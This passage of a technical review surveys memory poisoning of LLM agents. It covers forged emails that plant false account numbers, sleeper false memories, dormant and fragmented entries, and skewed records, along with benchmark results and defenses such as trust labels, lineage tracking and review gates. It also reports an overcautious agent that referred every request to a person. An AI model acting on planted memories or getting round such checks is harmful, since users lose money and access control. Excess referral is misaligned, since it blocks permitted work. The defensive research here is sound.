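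| Harmful step in a learned procedure | – | – | 58.3% | 36.0% |

OpenClaw stored conditional requests almost four times as often as explicit ones, but both kinds led it to do what the attacker wanted about equally often, so storage alone would be a poor guide here. The difference between the programs is bigger. HERMES saves more freely and puts its saved memory into the model's instructions at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model decides to search it. Both design choices in HERMES help the attacker, though they should also help an honest user on long tasks. The results come from a single model, and for email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers gave the agent the content in a labeled block instead of letting it fetch the content with a tool.

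Filters built for prompt injection caught only some of these attacks. Dash and colleagues tested four, and the best flagged 67.7% of the attacks and 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84.4% of attacks with telltale signs such as an explicit command, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or experience. A false fact contains no instruction for a filter to find. Retraining the filters on memory attacks barely helped.

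### Sleeper memories

Pulipaka's group studied what it calls sleeper poisoning, in which a document causes an assistant to store a fabricated memory about its user. The memory has no effect until a related topic comes up. The group used 700 pairs, each consisting of a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs the memory concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, and in 200 it concerned actions the assistant should take, such as how to handle files.

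When GPT-5.5 managed its own memory, it stored false preferences and beliefs in 99.8% of cases, which is the most quoted result and the highest of many figures. The rate for false memories about actions was 91.5%. When a separate program decided what to save, the rates were 75.0% for preferences and 46.5% for actions. A simpler attack from earlier work got a false preference into GPT-5.5's memory only 4.2% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much harder to poison, with rates of 64.2% for preferences and 6.5% for actions when it managed its own memory.

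The researchers placed false memories in the store themselves so that they could measure the later stages with equal numbers for every model. A memory manager retrieved these memories at least 90% of the time on related requests. Once a false memory about an action was in the context, the models acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases.

The group then combined the stages. With a separate program managing the memory, the whole attack succeeded on related requests in 41% to 74% of cases for preferences and beliefs, depending on the model, and in 3% to 66% for actions. On unrelated requests, it succeeded in at most 5% of cases. The stages need separate figures because a model's rates can differ widely between them. In this setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 5.5% of the false memories about actions, but it acted on 60% of those it retrieved. Multiplying its three rates gives about 3%.

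Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on each of three public chat services, choosing attacks that had already worked in the laboratory. ChatGPT and Claude each stored 24 of the false memories, and Kimi stored 22. Because of that selection, these results don't estimate how often a new attack would succeed, but they do show that the weakness exists in products people use.

Warnings in the assistant's instructions helped some models a lot, but helped others only until the attack changed. With one carefully tuned warning, Kimi K2.6 stored 6.2% of the false preferences under the original attack and 64.6% under an attack adapted to the warning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored none in either case.

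### GhostWriter and its defense

Torres and colleagues tested GhostWriter on five memory systems, each with four models, in a simulated office. Every agent built a memory from five days of harmless emails, meetings and calendar events, then received one malicious email or invitation. The 16 scenarios include replacements, such as the changed address, and additions, such as a new recipient for client correspondence. The published averages don't separate the two.

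The agents stored the content in about 98% of cases and acted on it in about 60%. (The paper describes the second figure as the rate after retrieval. If so, the rate for the whole attack is somewhat lower, since some agents often failed to retrieve the entry.)

The 98% is less alarming than it sounds because most of these systems store nearly everything they read, and a record of a forged email does harm only when the agent treats the email's claim as a fact. The results for ExpeL, which stores past attempts as examples to learn from, are consistent with this. It acted on the false content less often than the other systems overall, in 28% to 63% of cases depending on the model. The researchers think this is because it treats memories as examples and not as authoritative facts. The same design made it far more vulnerable to an ordinary prompt injection, which worked against it 92% of the time.

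The group's defense, AM-Sentry, works at two points. A saving policy decides what may enter the store, and a screen checks each entry again when a search returns it. In the strictest policy, a language model scores a proposed entry from 0 to 1 on seven points. If the entry could do harm by changing the agent's behavior, the policy rejects it outright. Otherwise it calculates

F = 0.6 · C + 0.4 · N

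C is the average of the scores for sensitivity and for trust in the source. N is the average of four other scores: whether the entry contradicts stored memories, whether it gives instructions, whether anyone could verify it, and whether it has a clear future use. The policy rejects anything with F below 0.4. A second model then checks for signs that the email manipulated the first model.

Contradiction is one of four items in N, so even a direct conflict with several memories lowers F by only 0.1. That is probably sensible, because every genuine change of address would also lower F by 0.1. The defense therefore relies mainly on where an entry came from and what it could do, so it can also act against false extensions.

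With GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strictest policy let in about 15% of the attacks. With Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, it let in 77%. Adding the screen brought the success rate of the whole attack below 12% for the first three and to 20% for Llama. The agents' answers on ordinary office questions got only slightly worse. When the researchers asked a GPT model to look for prompt injection instead, it caught 85% of the attacks written as commands and 6% of those written as polite statements.

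None of these attackers knew about the defense, and the group says that one who knew about its checks might get around them. The group also chose the weights in the formula by intuition.

### Effects over many later tasks

Measuring how long a false memory stays active requires more than one follow-up request. In MemoryDojo, published in November 2026, an agent works through a series of tasks, starting each with a fresh context but keeping the same memory. The attacker's text appears only once, in the result of a tool call. Of the benchmark's 155 series, 93 stay within one area, such as banking or travel, 31 mix several areas, and 31 begin with about 50 earlier conversations in memory.

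The table gives results for the 93 series in one area, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent. The last two columns give the share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, the first for a standard attack and the second for a stronger one fitted to each memory system.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, stronger attack |
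|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

Four of the five systems stored the content almost every time, but the share of later tasks affected ranged from 8% to 21%. Graphiti often protected its user by accident. In one banking run, it stored the attacker's text word for word in its session record, but its search returns short facts about relations, which did not include the text.

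Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues also traced which entries carried the content into later tasks. Sometimes it was the original entry, and sometimes the agent had retrieved the false content, acted on it and written a new entry that repeated it. With the standard attack, such copies played a part in 18% to 40% of the tasks where harmful content came back.

The attack was weaker when the memory already held 50 earlier conversations. It affected between 0% and 5.3% of later tasks, a lower share for every system than in the mixed series without that history, because the false entry competed with more entries in each search. But a low rate per task can still affect many users over time. With Memora, the affected 5.3% of tasks were spread across 45% of the series.

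### What a check at write time misses

In July 2026, Gao, Xia and colleagues published a benchmark, also called *MemPoison*, that directly tests how far a contradiction check helps. They sorted its 1,227 cases by when the harm becomes visible. In the simplest cases, a single entry is harmful on its own, such as a false claim that a company's software service has moved to a new address. In others, several entries look harmless separately and lead to a harmful action only when the agent reads them together. In the rest, an entry stays dormant until a certain task comes up, such as the monthly financial report.

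The group ran the cases on ten models and three kinds of store. The figures are the average share of responses that matched what the attacker wanted.

| Defense | Single entry | Several entries combined | Dormant entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Ranking by reliability of source at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Consistency check at write time | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
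| Several defenses together | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check removed nearly nine tenths of the harm from single entries but just over half of the harm from combined ones. Accuracy on harmless tasks fell slightly, from 94.4% to 93.7%. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap in harm reduction to the limited information available when an entry is written. At that point, a fragment is a plausible remark, and a dormant entry is a plausible rule for a task that nobody has requested yet. Blocking everything that might later form part of an attack would also block a lot of useful information.

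An agent that checks each new entry against everything that follows from the store, as in belief revision theory, could catch the last fragment of an attack, but only if the fragments together imply something that contradicts the store. If the agent has never recorded which server it should use, fragments that lead it to the wrong server are all extensions, and so is the conclusion they imply.

An attack split into fragments works only if the agent retrieves all the pieces together. With write-time defenses in place, 38.6% of these attacks got into the store and then failed because a search didn't return the full set. When a search did return the full set, the fragments changed the response 83.6% of the time. Content from tools and from other agents did more damage than content from the user. Stores that kept text in whole passages were more vulnerable than those that broke it into separate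 facts.

### False lessons from true records

An attack can also succeed without any false statement from the attacker. Suppose a supplier has delivered late half the time, but an assistant's memory retains only the on-time deliveries. The records are all true and consistent with one another, but the assistant wrongly concludes from them that the supplier is reliable and writes that false entry into memory itself.

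Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, built a benchmark for this kind of distortion. They compare a memory formed under fair conditions with one formed under skewed conditions, changing one thing at a time:

- the content that the agent commits to memory
- the evidence, by replacing some true records with fabricated ones
- the scope, by leaving out signs that a lesson applies only in certain circumstances
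- the selection of records that the agent keeps
- the order in which it combines them

The last three use only authentic records. The benchmark has 1,016 cases, and the results cover only questions that a model answered properly both without any memory and with the fairly formed one. When models chose from a list of answers, a skewed memory produced the wrong behavior in an average of 35% to 84% of these cases, depending on the model. When they answered freely, the range was 49% to 87%. Claude Sonnet 5 was the least affected and Gemini 3.7 Flash the most.

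The selection and order of records can affect how a model behaves. DeepSeek-V4-Flash behaved properly on 96.2% of questions when it could use the whole pool of records, but on 28.8% when it had a skewed selection from that pool. With the same records in different orders, it behaved properly on 77.5% of questions when the order was random and on 42.1% when the researchers had chosen the order to mislead it.

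The best of five existing defenses lowered the average attack success rate on DeepSeek-V4-Flash only from 58.8% to 50.6%, almost entirely by reducing the effect of order. Another, which checks entries for harmful content, made almost no difference, as one would expect when the records are true.

These rates measure how easily skewed conditions mislead a model, not how often an outsider could create those conditions. In the experiments on selection and order, the researchers directly controlled which records the agent kept and in what sequence. An attacker who can only send emails would have to influence both indirectly. The same distortions can arise without an attacker, for example when a system keeps only its successes.

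### When the false entry comes first

*Accept Changes, Reject Attacks* (2026) explains why making stored entries hard to change fails as a general defense against false replacements, which work by displacing true entries. Following a real change requires writing the new information, and blocking an attack requires not writing it, so no fixed rule for writing can do both. Tests of memory have hidden this problem. Ordinary benchmarks contain no attacks, so a system that writes everything does well on them, and most tests of defenses don't check whether genuine changes still get through, so a system that never changes a stored fact does well on those.

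Resistance to change also protects whatever arrived first, true or false. Suppose the company takes on a new supplier, and a thief emails a false account number before the supplier's first invoice arrives. The store holds no account for this supplier, so the false number is an extension and goes in without a conflict. The real number, when it arrives on the invoice, then contradicts the store. An assistant that favors established entries will reject the real number, on the invoice and in every later reminder, and pay the thief. An assistant that always takes the newest value would get this case right, but it would pay the thief in the earlier case, where the forged email came second.

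Both rules depend only on the order of arrival, which the attacker can partly choose. AM-Sentry may have the same weakness. Its screen drops retrieved memories that contradict existing trusted information, so if a false entry were stored with a trusted label, the screen could discard the correction. The tests by Torres and colleagues could not have revealed this, because every agent's memory started with no malicious entries.

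## Which sources may overrule a stored belief

The Success postulate of belief revision theory also settles conflicts by order of arrival, always in favor of the latest claim. This suits a reasoner that has already decided to trust the claim and only needs to work out what else must change. The payments assistant, however, reads email from anyone who knows its address. Under Success, a thief's email about account 9038 would replace account 4471, and a stranger's email could then replace 9038, so whoever wrote last would decide where the company's money goes. Such an agent has to decide whether to accept a claim before it works out how to revise its beliefs.

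### Revision that can refuse a claim

In non-prioritized revision, new information does not automatically outrank old beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes several forms. Hansson's semi-revision works on a belief base A, such as a list of memory entries:

A ? p = (A ∪ {p})!

The agent adds p to the list, then repairs the list (the exclamation mark) by giving up either p or enough older beliefs to make it consistent. David Makinson's screened revision instead protects a set of core beliefs and accepts a new sentence only if it is consistent with them. The assistant could protect company policy this way, but if it protected the account number, it would also refuse genuine changes to that number.

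Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility limited revision*, studied ways of constructing a more general operation. Let C be the set of sentences the agent considers credible:

K ? p = K\*p if p ∈ C, and K ? p = K if p ∉ C

When the agent refuses a sentence, its beliefs stay exactly as they were. Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2023), in *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions*, list conditions that researchers have proposed for C:

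- If a sentence is credible, so is any logically equivalent sentence.
- If a sentence is credible, so is everything that follows from it.
- No self-contradictory sentence is credible.
- If K is consistent, everything in K is credible.
- If p is not credible and q is, then K\*q contains ¬p. Credible news never removes the denial of an incredible claim.

Together, the last two conditions have an awkward consequence for memory. Suppose K is consistent and p is not credible.

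1. K contains every logical truth, such as "The account ends in 4471 or it doesn't". Call this sentence t. Since t is in K, it is credible.
2. Revising by t changes nothing, so K\*t = K.
3. Since t is credible and p is not, K\*t contains ¬p.
4. Therefore K contains ¬p.

The agent can refuse only sentences that contradict its beliefs. It has to accept every extension, including the false note that the finance director has already phoned the supplier.

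Garapa and colleagues' operation avoids this by using two levels of credibility, C_H (high) and C_L (low):

K ⊙ p = K\*p if p ∈ C_H, (K\*p) ∩ K if p ∈ C_L, and K otherwise

For a sentence in C_L, the agent gives up whatever contradicts it but does not adopt it. If the email about 9038 has low credibility, the assistant stops believing that the account ends in 4471 and pays neither account. The note about the phone call contradicts nothing, so K\*p contains all of K, the intersection is just K, and the note then has no effect.

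Low credibility still gives the sender some power, because one doubtful email is enough to stop a payment.

The theory leaves the choice of C, the set of credible sentences, largely open. In *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026), the agent ranks possible situations and ignores a sentence if the ranking yields no best situation in which the sentence is true. But C doesn't record who asserted each sentence. "The account ends in 9038" may be credible from the supplier's finance office and not from a stranger, so a memory system has to judge each claim together with its source.

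### Four grounds for overruling a stored belief

A claim may deserve to overrule a stored belief because it is newer, its source has authority over the matter, it has more independent support, or the agent can check it directly. These reasons often favor different claims. In the table, the assistant has a contract that lists the supplier's account as 4471, then receives evidence that it is 9038.

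| Evidence for 9038 | Newer than the contract? | Source with authority? | Independent support? | Checked? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email from the supplier's address, which nine colleagues forward | Yes | Unknown | No | No | Hold the payment and call the supplier |
| Two of the supplier's drivers mention the new account separately | Yes | No | Yes | No | Call the supplier |
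| A signed letter from the supplier's finance director, dated a month before the contract | No | Yes | No | No | Keep 4471 |
| The supplier's finance office confirms 9038 when a clerk calls the number in the contract | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Pay 9038 |

Recency is most useful for choosing between two claims when both come from the same reliable source and the fact can change. It is weak evidence when the claims come from different sources, because anyone can send a newer message.

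A source has authority only over certain subjects. The finance director at the assistant's own company can decide whether to pay the supplier, but not which account the supplier uses. An email that appears to come from the supplier's finance office has that office's authority only if it really came from there.

Independent support is easy to overestimate. If H is the claim that the supplier now uses 9038, a report r changes the odds of H like this:

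new odds = old odds × P(r | H) / P(r | ¬H)

Suppose the odds that a claim is true start at 1 to 50, and a report is ten times as likely if the claim is true. One report raises the odds to 1 to 5, and two independent reports raise them to 2 to 1. But if the first report is an email, and colleagues who forward every email they get send nine copies of it, the odds stay at 1 to 5. Given the first email, the copies are equally likely whether or not the claim is true.

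A memory store can hide this copying. The original email, a colleague's forwarded copy, the assistant's summary and a lesson it wrote after paying may become four entries that appear to agree. The system has to trace them to their origin before it counts them. (GovMem, which the next section covers, tries to estimate independent support.)

A direct check works differently because the agent chooses where to look. A thief who controls a supplier's mailbox can reply to an email asking for confirmation, but probably can't answer a call to the telephone number in the contract. The agent can also check some facts without asking anyone. For example, it can test a claim about a server's address by connecting to the server.

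### Reliable corrections and rumors

An agent can weigh sources only if its memory records them. Ding and Wu tested six memory systems with MemProbe, a suite of episodes that includes a set modeled on psychology experiments about misleading information. In that set, conflicting values come from users, assistants, tools, outdated records and third parties. A system should accept a reliable correction from the user or a trusted tool, but keep its old value when the new one is a rumor or an assistant's invention.

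The table gives the percentage of correct answers on these episodes. It also gives the percentage across the whole suite for questions about where a value came from or what happened to a conflicting value. The researchers sorted the errors on questions about sources by hand, and the last two columns give the counts.

| System | Misinformation episodes | Questions about source or conflict | Errors: source missing from memory | Errors: source present but misread |
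|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation, no memory system | 91.1% | 66.1% | – | – |
| A-MEM | 85.7% | 64.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Cognee | 80.4% | 64.5% | 1 | 9 |
| LangMem | 66.1% | 46.8% | 10 | 9 |
| Graphiti | 60.7% | 41.9% | 11 | 8 |
| MemoryOS | 55.4% | 33.9% | 13 | 9 |
| Mem0 | 46.4% | 17.7% | 20 | 7 |

The same model answered the questions for every system and misread stored sources about equally often in each. Most of the difference between the systems came from sources they failed to keep. The two systems that kept the most sources also did best on the misinformation episodes.

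Those scores combine corrections that a system should accept with rumors that it should resist. Ding and Wu report the two separately only for the whole suite, where LangMem answered 63.4% of questions correctly when it should have accepted an update and 67.0% when it should have kept its old value. Graphiti scored 58.9% and 66.1%, and MemoryOS 54.5% and 66.1%, so all three often failed at both tasks.

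A rule that always returned the latest value answered only 18.8% of questions correctly. Many episodes mention irrelevant values near the end, which the rule returns by mistake, but the figure also includes questions about sources and history that the rule can't answer.

The misinformation set has only 14 episodes, with four questions each. On a second suite of 40 episodes, with new kinds of facts and text from a different model, A-MEM again scored highest (95.5% overall) and Mem0 lowest (42.8%).

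MemProbe also treats repeated confirmation as a reason to make a fact harder to overwrite. This is sensible when a user confirms a preference several times, but a system that also counted forwarded emails as confirmation would wrongly make the thief's claim harder to overwrite.

### When hearsay becomes a fact

Memory systems can also lose a speaker's doubt. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested this with an agent that controls access to a company's systems. An employee named Alice has "viewer" clearance, but someone has casually remarked that she was promoted to "admin". Mem0 and LangMem both rewrote the remark as fact in all five wordings Kwon tried. For example, Mem0 turned "a user mentioned Alice was promoted" into "Alice's clearance is admin". A store that kept each message word for word avoided this.

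Zep did better in one respect, never turning "probably an admin" into a flat fact across 12 test subjects. But it removed the source from an attributed claim all 12 times and turned "rumor has it" into a plain assertion 11 times. It kept the original messages but also stored the more confident versions.

Kwon then put different versions of the false claim directly into the prompt, without a memory system. When the prompt stated flatly that Alice was an admin, the agent wrongly granted access in 81% of cases with each of five models, the highest rate possible given the mix of requests. Adding "a user states" lowered the rate to 47% with Claude Haiku 4.5 but made little or no difference with the others. A forged attribution to a "system of record" left it at 81% with all five. Adding "probably" lowered it to 0% with the two Claude models and to between 24% and 40% with the rest. Adding "reportedly"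 left it at 81% with four models and 68% with the fifth.

The agents therefore responded more to how confident a claim sounded than to its stated source. This tendency may be partly fading, since the newer GPT-5.4 granted only 5% of requests based on hearsay. But an attacker can always write confidently, so preserving doubt mainly protects against honest remarks that turn out to be wrong or outdated.

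This can cause harm even without an attacker. In four further conversations, Alice really had been an admin, but the company later revoked her clearance and the memory system received no record of the change. Mem0 and LangMem kept the old promotion as a current fact, and the agent granted every request that exceeded her real clearance. When the conversation included the revocation, both systems updated the entry and the agent granted none of them.

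Kwon tried several remedies. Labeling the claim "unverified" did not reliably help. Telling the agent to distrust its memory stopped the wrong decisions, but the agent then referred every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. When Kwon instructed the memory system to preserve doubts in the entries it wrote, wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on statements that were confident and true.

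The best remedy was to let the agent also look Alice up in a staff directory. It then made no wrong grants with any of the three models tested and no longer had to refer requests to a person. However, the directory was always right, and Kwon did not test an outdated or forged one. All the scenarios were artificial, so the results don't show how often memory systems cause such errors in real use.

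### Trust labels set by the channel

If a model can't reliably judge a source from the wording of an entry, a program can record the channel through which the entry arrived. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this in Aegis, an open-source memory system developed by Karunanidhi's own company. Aegis gives what the user says a higher trust label than web pages, tool output and messages from other agents. A writer can give its entry a lower trust label than the writer's own level, but not a higher one. A web page that describes itself as an official record therefore still gets the label "untrusted".

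The label records only how the entry arrived. An untrusted entry can be true, and an entry from the user can be false. Aegis uses the label when it ranks search results:

score(m) = w_s · sim(q, m) + w_t · τ(m) + other terms

Here sim is the similarity between a question q and an entry m, τ(m) is 0 for untrusted entries and 0.7 for ordinary internal ones, and w_s and w_t are weights. If the other terms are equal, an internal entry outranks an untrusted one unless the untrusted entry's similarity is higher by at least 0.7 · w_t / w_s.

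Karunanidhi added 360 false entries, about 1.2% of the stored text, to the histories for 120 LongMemEval questions. The entries were plain statements with no instructions to the model. Without the trust term, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. A screening step rejected none of the 360 entries, though it caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections in another test.

With the default weights (w_t = 0.15 and w_s = 0.60), the margin was 0.175, smaller than the 0.32 similarity advantage that the false entries gained by echoing the wording of the questions. Accuracy was only 31.7%. Raising w_t to 0.35 and lowering w_s to 0.45 widened the margin to 0.544, and accuracy rose to 47.5%.

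The new weights protected the memory by excluding nearly everything untrusted. If an internal entry has a similarity of 0.5 to the question, an untrusted one needs more than 1.04 to outrank it, and cosine similarity can't exceed 1. Karunanidhi tested the consequences with two more collections:

- In one, many harmless entries were also untrusted, but none contained an answer. Accuracy under attack rose from 31.7% to 70.0%, partly because the weights also removed irrelevant text.
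- In the other, there was no attack, but the entries containing the answers were untrusted. Accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%, and the search found none of the answers.

The second collection is an extreme case. Karunanidhi estimates that a system with 10% of its evidence in untrusted entries would fail to answer about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer. The failure was at least visible, since the agent admitted in 96.2% of its replies that it didn't know. For the payments assistant, these weights would hide a supplier's genuine email about a new account along with a thief's.

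Karunanidhi suggests limiting the number of untrusted entries retrieved instead of lowering their scores, but has not built or tested this. The attacker in these tests also did not try to adapt to the defense.

The tests also did not cover false content with a trusted label. A trusted label can be wrong even if writers can't raise it directly. Karunanidhi cites Yedidel Louck's argument that an attacker can get an untrusted claim relabeled as trusted through the agent's own summary, a trusted tool that repeats it, or faked corroboration.

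### Distrust that follows derived entries

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) addresses false claims that enter an agent's memory through its own summaries. Suppose the assistant reads a forged email and writes "The supplier now uses account 9038" in its notes. The assistant did write the note, so a signature proving who wrote it doesn't reveal that the claim came from a forged email.

MemLineage signs every entry and records its parents, the older entries that influenced it. Each link from a parent p to a new entry c has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, every entry in the model's context gets a weight of 1. Another version has a second model estimate each entry's influence. The new entry then inherits the worst label among its strong parents:

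trust(c) = max { trust(p) : p is a parent of c and w(p, c) > τ }

Higher numbers mean less trust, from 0 for trusted to 3 for external. τ is now the threshold for a strong link. Distrust passes through any number of summaries as long as every link is strong.

The agent can still use these entries to answer ordinary questions. Before a sensitive action, such as a payment, a separate program checks where each detail came from. Its rules specify which sources have authority over which subjects. For example, a trusted bill or a new request from the user may supply the recipient of a transfer, but an outside note may not. If the agent proposes a recipient from an outside note and a trusted bill lists a different one, the program can substitute the recipient on the bill. If there is only outside evidence, the program refuses the payment.

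MemLineage was tested against three kinds of attack using a scripted agent. All three succeeded without a defense, signatures alone stopped one, and MemLineage stopped all three. Because the script fixed the agent's behavior, these results mainly show that the mechanism works as designed. Tests with live models were small. In one, a model summarized an outside document in one session and used the summary in the next. GPT-5.3-codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials without a defense and in none of 20 with MemLineage, though the true rate with MemLineage could still be as high as about 16%.

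Checking each detail separately also allowed more tasks to be completed. In 13 scripted tasks that mixed trusted and untrusted information, a rule that blocked any sensitive action while untrusted text was in context allowed none to be completed. MemLineage's rules allowed 9 and blocked the attacker's values in all 13.

The protection depends on recording the right links. By default, MemLineage treats an entry with no strong parent as trusted, so the protection fails if an agent omits the source of a summary. It can also fail over long chains. If the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later one is 70% as strong as the one before, the fifth has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. That is below a threshold of 0.3, so the distrust is not passed on. Stricter settings closed these gaps in the scripted tests, but refusing sensitive actions based on entries without parents also blocked a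 legitimate reminder the user had entered directly.

True information from an untrusted channel has to wait for confirmation. If a supplier really changes banks and announces it by email, MemLineage would not let that email alone authorize a payment to the new account, 9038. If an old bill with a trusted label lists 4471, the program could even replace the correct new number with that outdated one.

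False content is harder to catch when it comes through a trusted channel. Microsoft found "Summarize with AI" buttons that send an assistant prewritten requests. MemLineage treats user prompts as trusted, so it would probably give these requests its best label. To catch a false claim in one of them, the assistant would need to check the claim against a source the attacker doesn't control.

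## Review gates for contradictory updates

Checking every new claim against an outside source would leave an agent little time for other work, so its memory system needs a rule for choosing which writes to check. A review gate applies such a rule and accepts, rejects or holds each write before it takes effect. The simplest gate lets extensions through and stops contradictions.

### Whether contradictions deserve stricter checks

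The argument for that version goes like this:

1. An extension leaves every old conclusion standing.
2. A contradiction forces the agent to give up at least one old belief.
3. An agent that gives up a belief may lose a truth.
4. Contradictions therefore deserve more scrutiny than extensions.

Extensions leave the stored entries in place, but they can still change what the agent does. The forged note about the finance director's phone call could cost the company as much as replacing account 4471 with 9038.

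Contradictions force a choice, though a store that supersedes entries can reverse it later. Agents also lose information through writes that contradict nothing. *MEMOIR* (Anand, Raj and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory system that periodically merges related entries into shorter ones. When it merged 100 groups of entries without screening, an auditing model from a different family found that 18 of the merges had lost information. With screening, the auditor found no losses in 100 merges, although the true rate could still be about 3%. Screening took up almost no extra space, since the store shrank by 1.42% with it and 1.55% without.

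Replacing a stored entry with an update that contradicts it can remove a true claim or correct a false one. A review gate that is strict only with contradictions therefore also protects false entries that were stored first.

A weaker argument for stricter checks does hold up. Two claims that cannot both be true have probabilities that add up to at most 1:

P(new) ≤ 1 − P(old)

If the assistant has weighed all its evidence and is 98% sure that the supplier's account still ends in 4471, it can be at most 2% sure that the account now ends in 9038. This limit doesn't apply to an extension, which adds information without contradicting the existing entry. A conflict with a well-supported entry is therefore a sign that either the new write or the existing entry is wrong. The conflict means much less if the existing entry was only a guess.

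The strictness of a check should depend on how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. A conflict with a well-supported entry makes a mistake more likely, but not necessarily more harmful. Under this rule, the note about the phone call and a new supplier's first account number both get a check, although neither contradicts anything. A user's switch from coffee to tea can be saved without one.

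### A write's path through a gate

Suppose the email about account 9038 arrives and the assistant proposes to store the new number. The gate first needs the entries that the number might affect. *Uni-Mem* enforces this in the program, which rejects any write unless the model has already received a search result while handling the same piece of dialogue. An empty result is enough, but the program rejects a write sent together with the first search because the model composed it before reading the result.

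Uni-Mem requires the model to search before it writes, but the model words its own searches, up to eight for each piece of dialogue. On reading about a broken leg, it could search for "commute", but a search for "basketball" would also satisfy the rule. The rule therefore doesn't ensure that the model searches for the right things. CUPMEM addresses this gap by predicting which slots are affected.

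Next, the gate classifies the conflict. MEMOIR's test for supersession considers two entries when their embeddings have a cosine of at least 0.85 and a word-based detector finds a negation or another sign of conflict. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, then judges the pair under three prompts:

- The first asks whether both entries concern the same fact and the newer one makes the older one outdated.
- The second asks the model to think of a timeline and decide whether the later entry changes the truth of the earlier one.
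- The third tells it to argue against deleting the old entry, by looking for any reading on which that entry is still true and useful.

MEMOIR retires the old entry only if at least two of the three answers are "SUPERSEDES". It counts an answer it cannot parse as a vote to keep the entry. If each judge were wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time:

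3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The judges, however, are all the same small model, given three different prompts, so they probably share many errors. In a preliminary test on ten long conversations, MEMOIR retired 24 entries. An audit found no mistakes, but with so few entries the true error rate could be almost 12%. Retiring them eliminated 68 of 82 chances to retrieve an outdated entry and made no clear difference to how often the system found the evidence it needed. Anand and colleagues leave a larger test to future work.

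The step that selects pairs for the judges is probably weaker. Yadav's contradictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.812, which is below MEMOIR's threshold, although scores from different embedding models are not strictly comparable. "The supplier's account ends in 9038" also contains no negation, so the judges might never receive it.

The judges also see only the two texts and their order, so they could well return "SUPERSEDES" for a forged notice under all three prompts. The gate therefore has to check the source separately, using the channel the claim came through and the entries it derives from.

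It also has to estimate the stakes. A program can do this roughly by ranking entries by type, with bank details, access rights and limits on the agent's own actions at the top and matters of taste at the bottom. The ranking will miss entries whose use nobody foresaw, so the facts behind an expensive or irreversible action need a second check just before the agent acts.

The gate can accept the write, reject it, or hold it for review. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, gives the reviewer the operation, the agent's identity, the original request, a comparison with the current state of the store and, optionally, a reason. The reviewer's reply records who decided and when.

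If the gate accepts 9038, the system should mark 4471 as superseded instead of overwriting it, then check that the change worked. *Memory, Know Your PLACE* (2026) describes a layer that works out what the store should contain after an update, makes the change, and reads the stored entries back. This check could catch a case where the system filed the new account number under a slightly different name and left 4471 active. The layer assumes the updates it receives can be trusted, so it checks only whether the store matches the gate's decision, not whether that decision was right.

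Last, the system rechecks entries that depended on the old value, such as a saved payment template. Each resulting change is also a write, often a contradictory one, so it should pass through the gate too. Otherwise, a reviewer who approves one account number could unknowingly approve a dozen other changes.

### When review is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a write is true. Accepting a false write costs A, rejecting a true one costs R, and a review costs c. The expected costs are then

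accept: (1 − p)A

reject: pR

review: c, if the reviewer is always right

Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that the supplier has moved to account 9038. If it accepts a false change, the company sends 20,000 pounds to a thief. If it rejects a genuine one, the payment bounces and the company pays 200 pounds in fees. Reviewing the change means phoning the supplier, which costs 15 pounds of a clerk's time. Accepting costs 0.05 × 20,000 = 1,000 pounds on average, rejecting costs 0.95 × 200 = 190, and reviewing costs 15. The assistant should therefore ask for a review, even though the change is very probably genuine.

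Reviewers make mistakes as well. Let α be the share of false writes that they approve and β the share of true writes that they turn away:

review: c + α(1 − p)A + βpR

If both rates are 10%, the review costs 15 + 100 + 19 = 134 pounds, which is much more than 15 pounds but still less than the 190 pounds for rejecting the change outright.

The table compares this with a trivial preference, such as whether the user likes bullet points, where either mistake causes annoyance valued at 5 pounds. All the amounts are invented.

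| Write, with p = 0.95 | Accept | Reject | Perfect review | Review with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New account number | 1,000 | 190 | 15 | 134 |
| Trivial preference | 0.25 | 4.75 | 15 | 15.50 |

The assistant should accept the write for the preference without review. A review would be more trouble than the worst mistake it could prevent, so it isn't worthwhile at any value of p.

The estimate of p hardly matters for the account number either. A perfect review beats rejection when p > c/R, which is 7.5%, and beats acceptance when p < 1 − c/A, which is 99.925%, so an assistant should make the same phone call whether it thinks the email is 50% or 99% likely to be genuine. This helps because a language model's confidence is unreliable and a skilled forger can raise it. For the gate, a reasonable estimate of the stakes matters more than a precise probability.

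These formulas have no separate term for contradiction, but a conflict with a well-supported entry lowers p. It can also raise A if accepting the write permanently erases a correct entry. Superseding the entry instead of erasing it avoids that extra loss, but no storage policy can reverse a payment that has already been sent.

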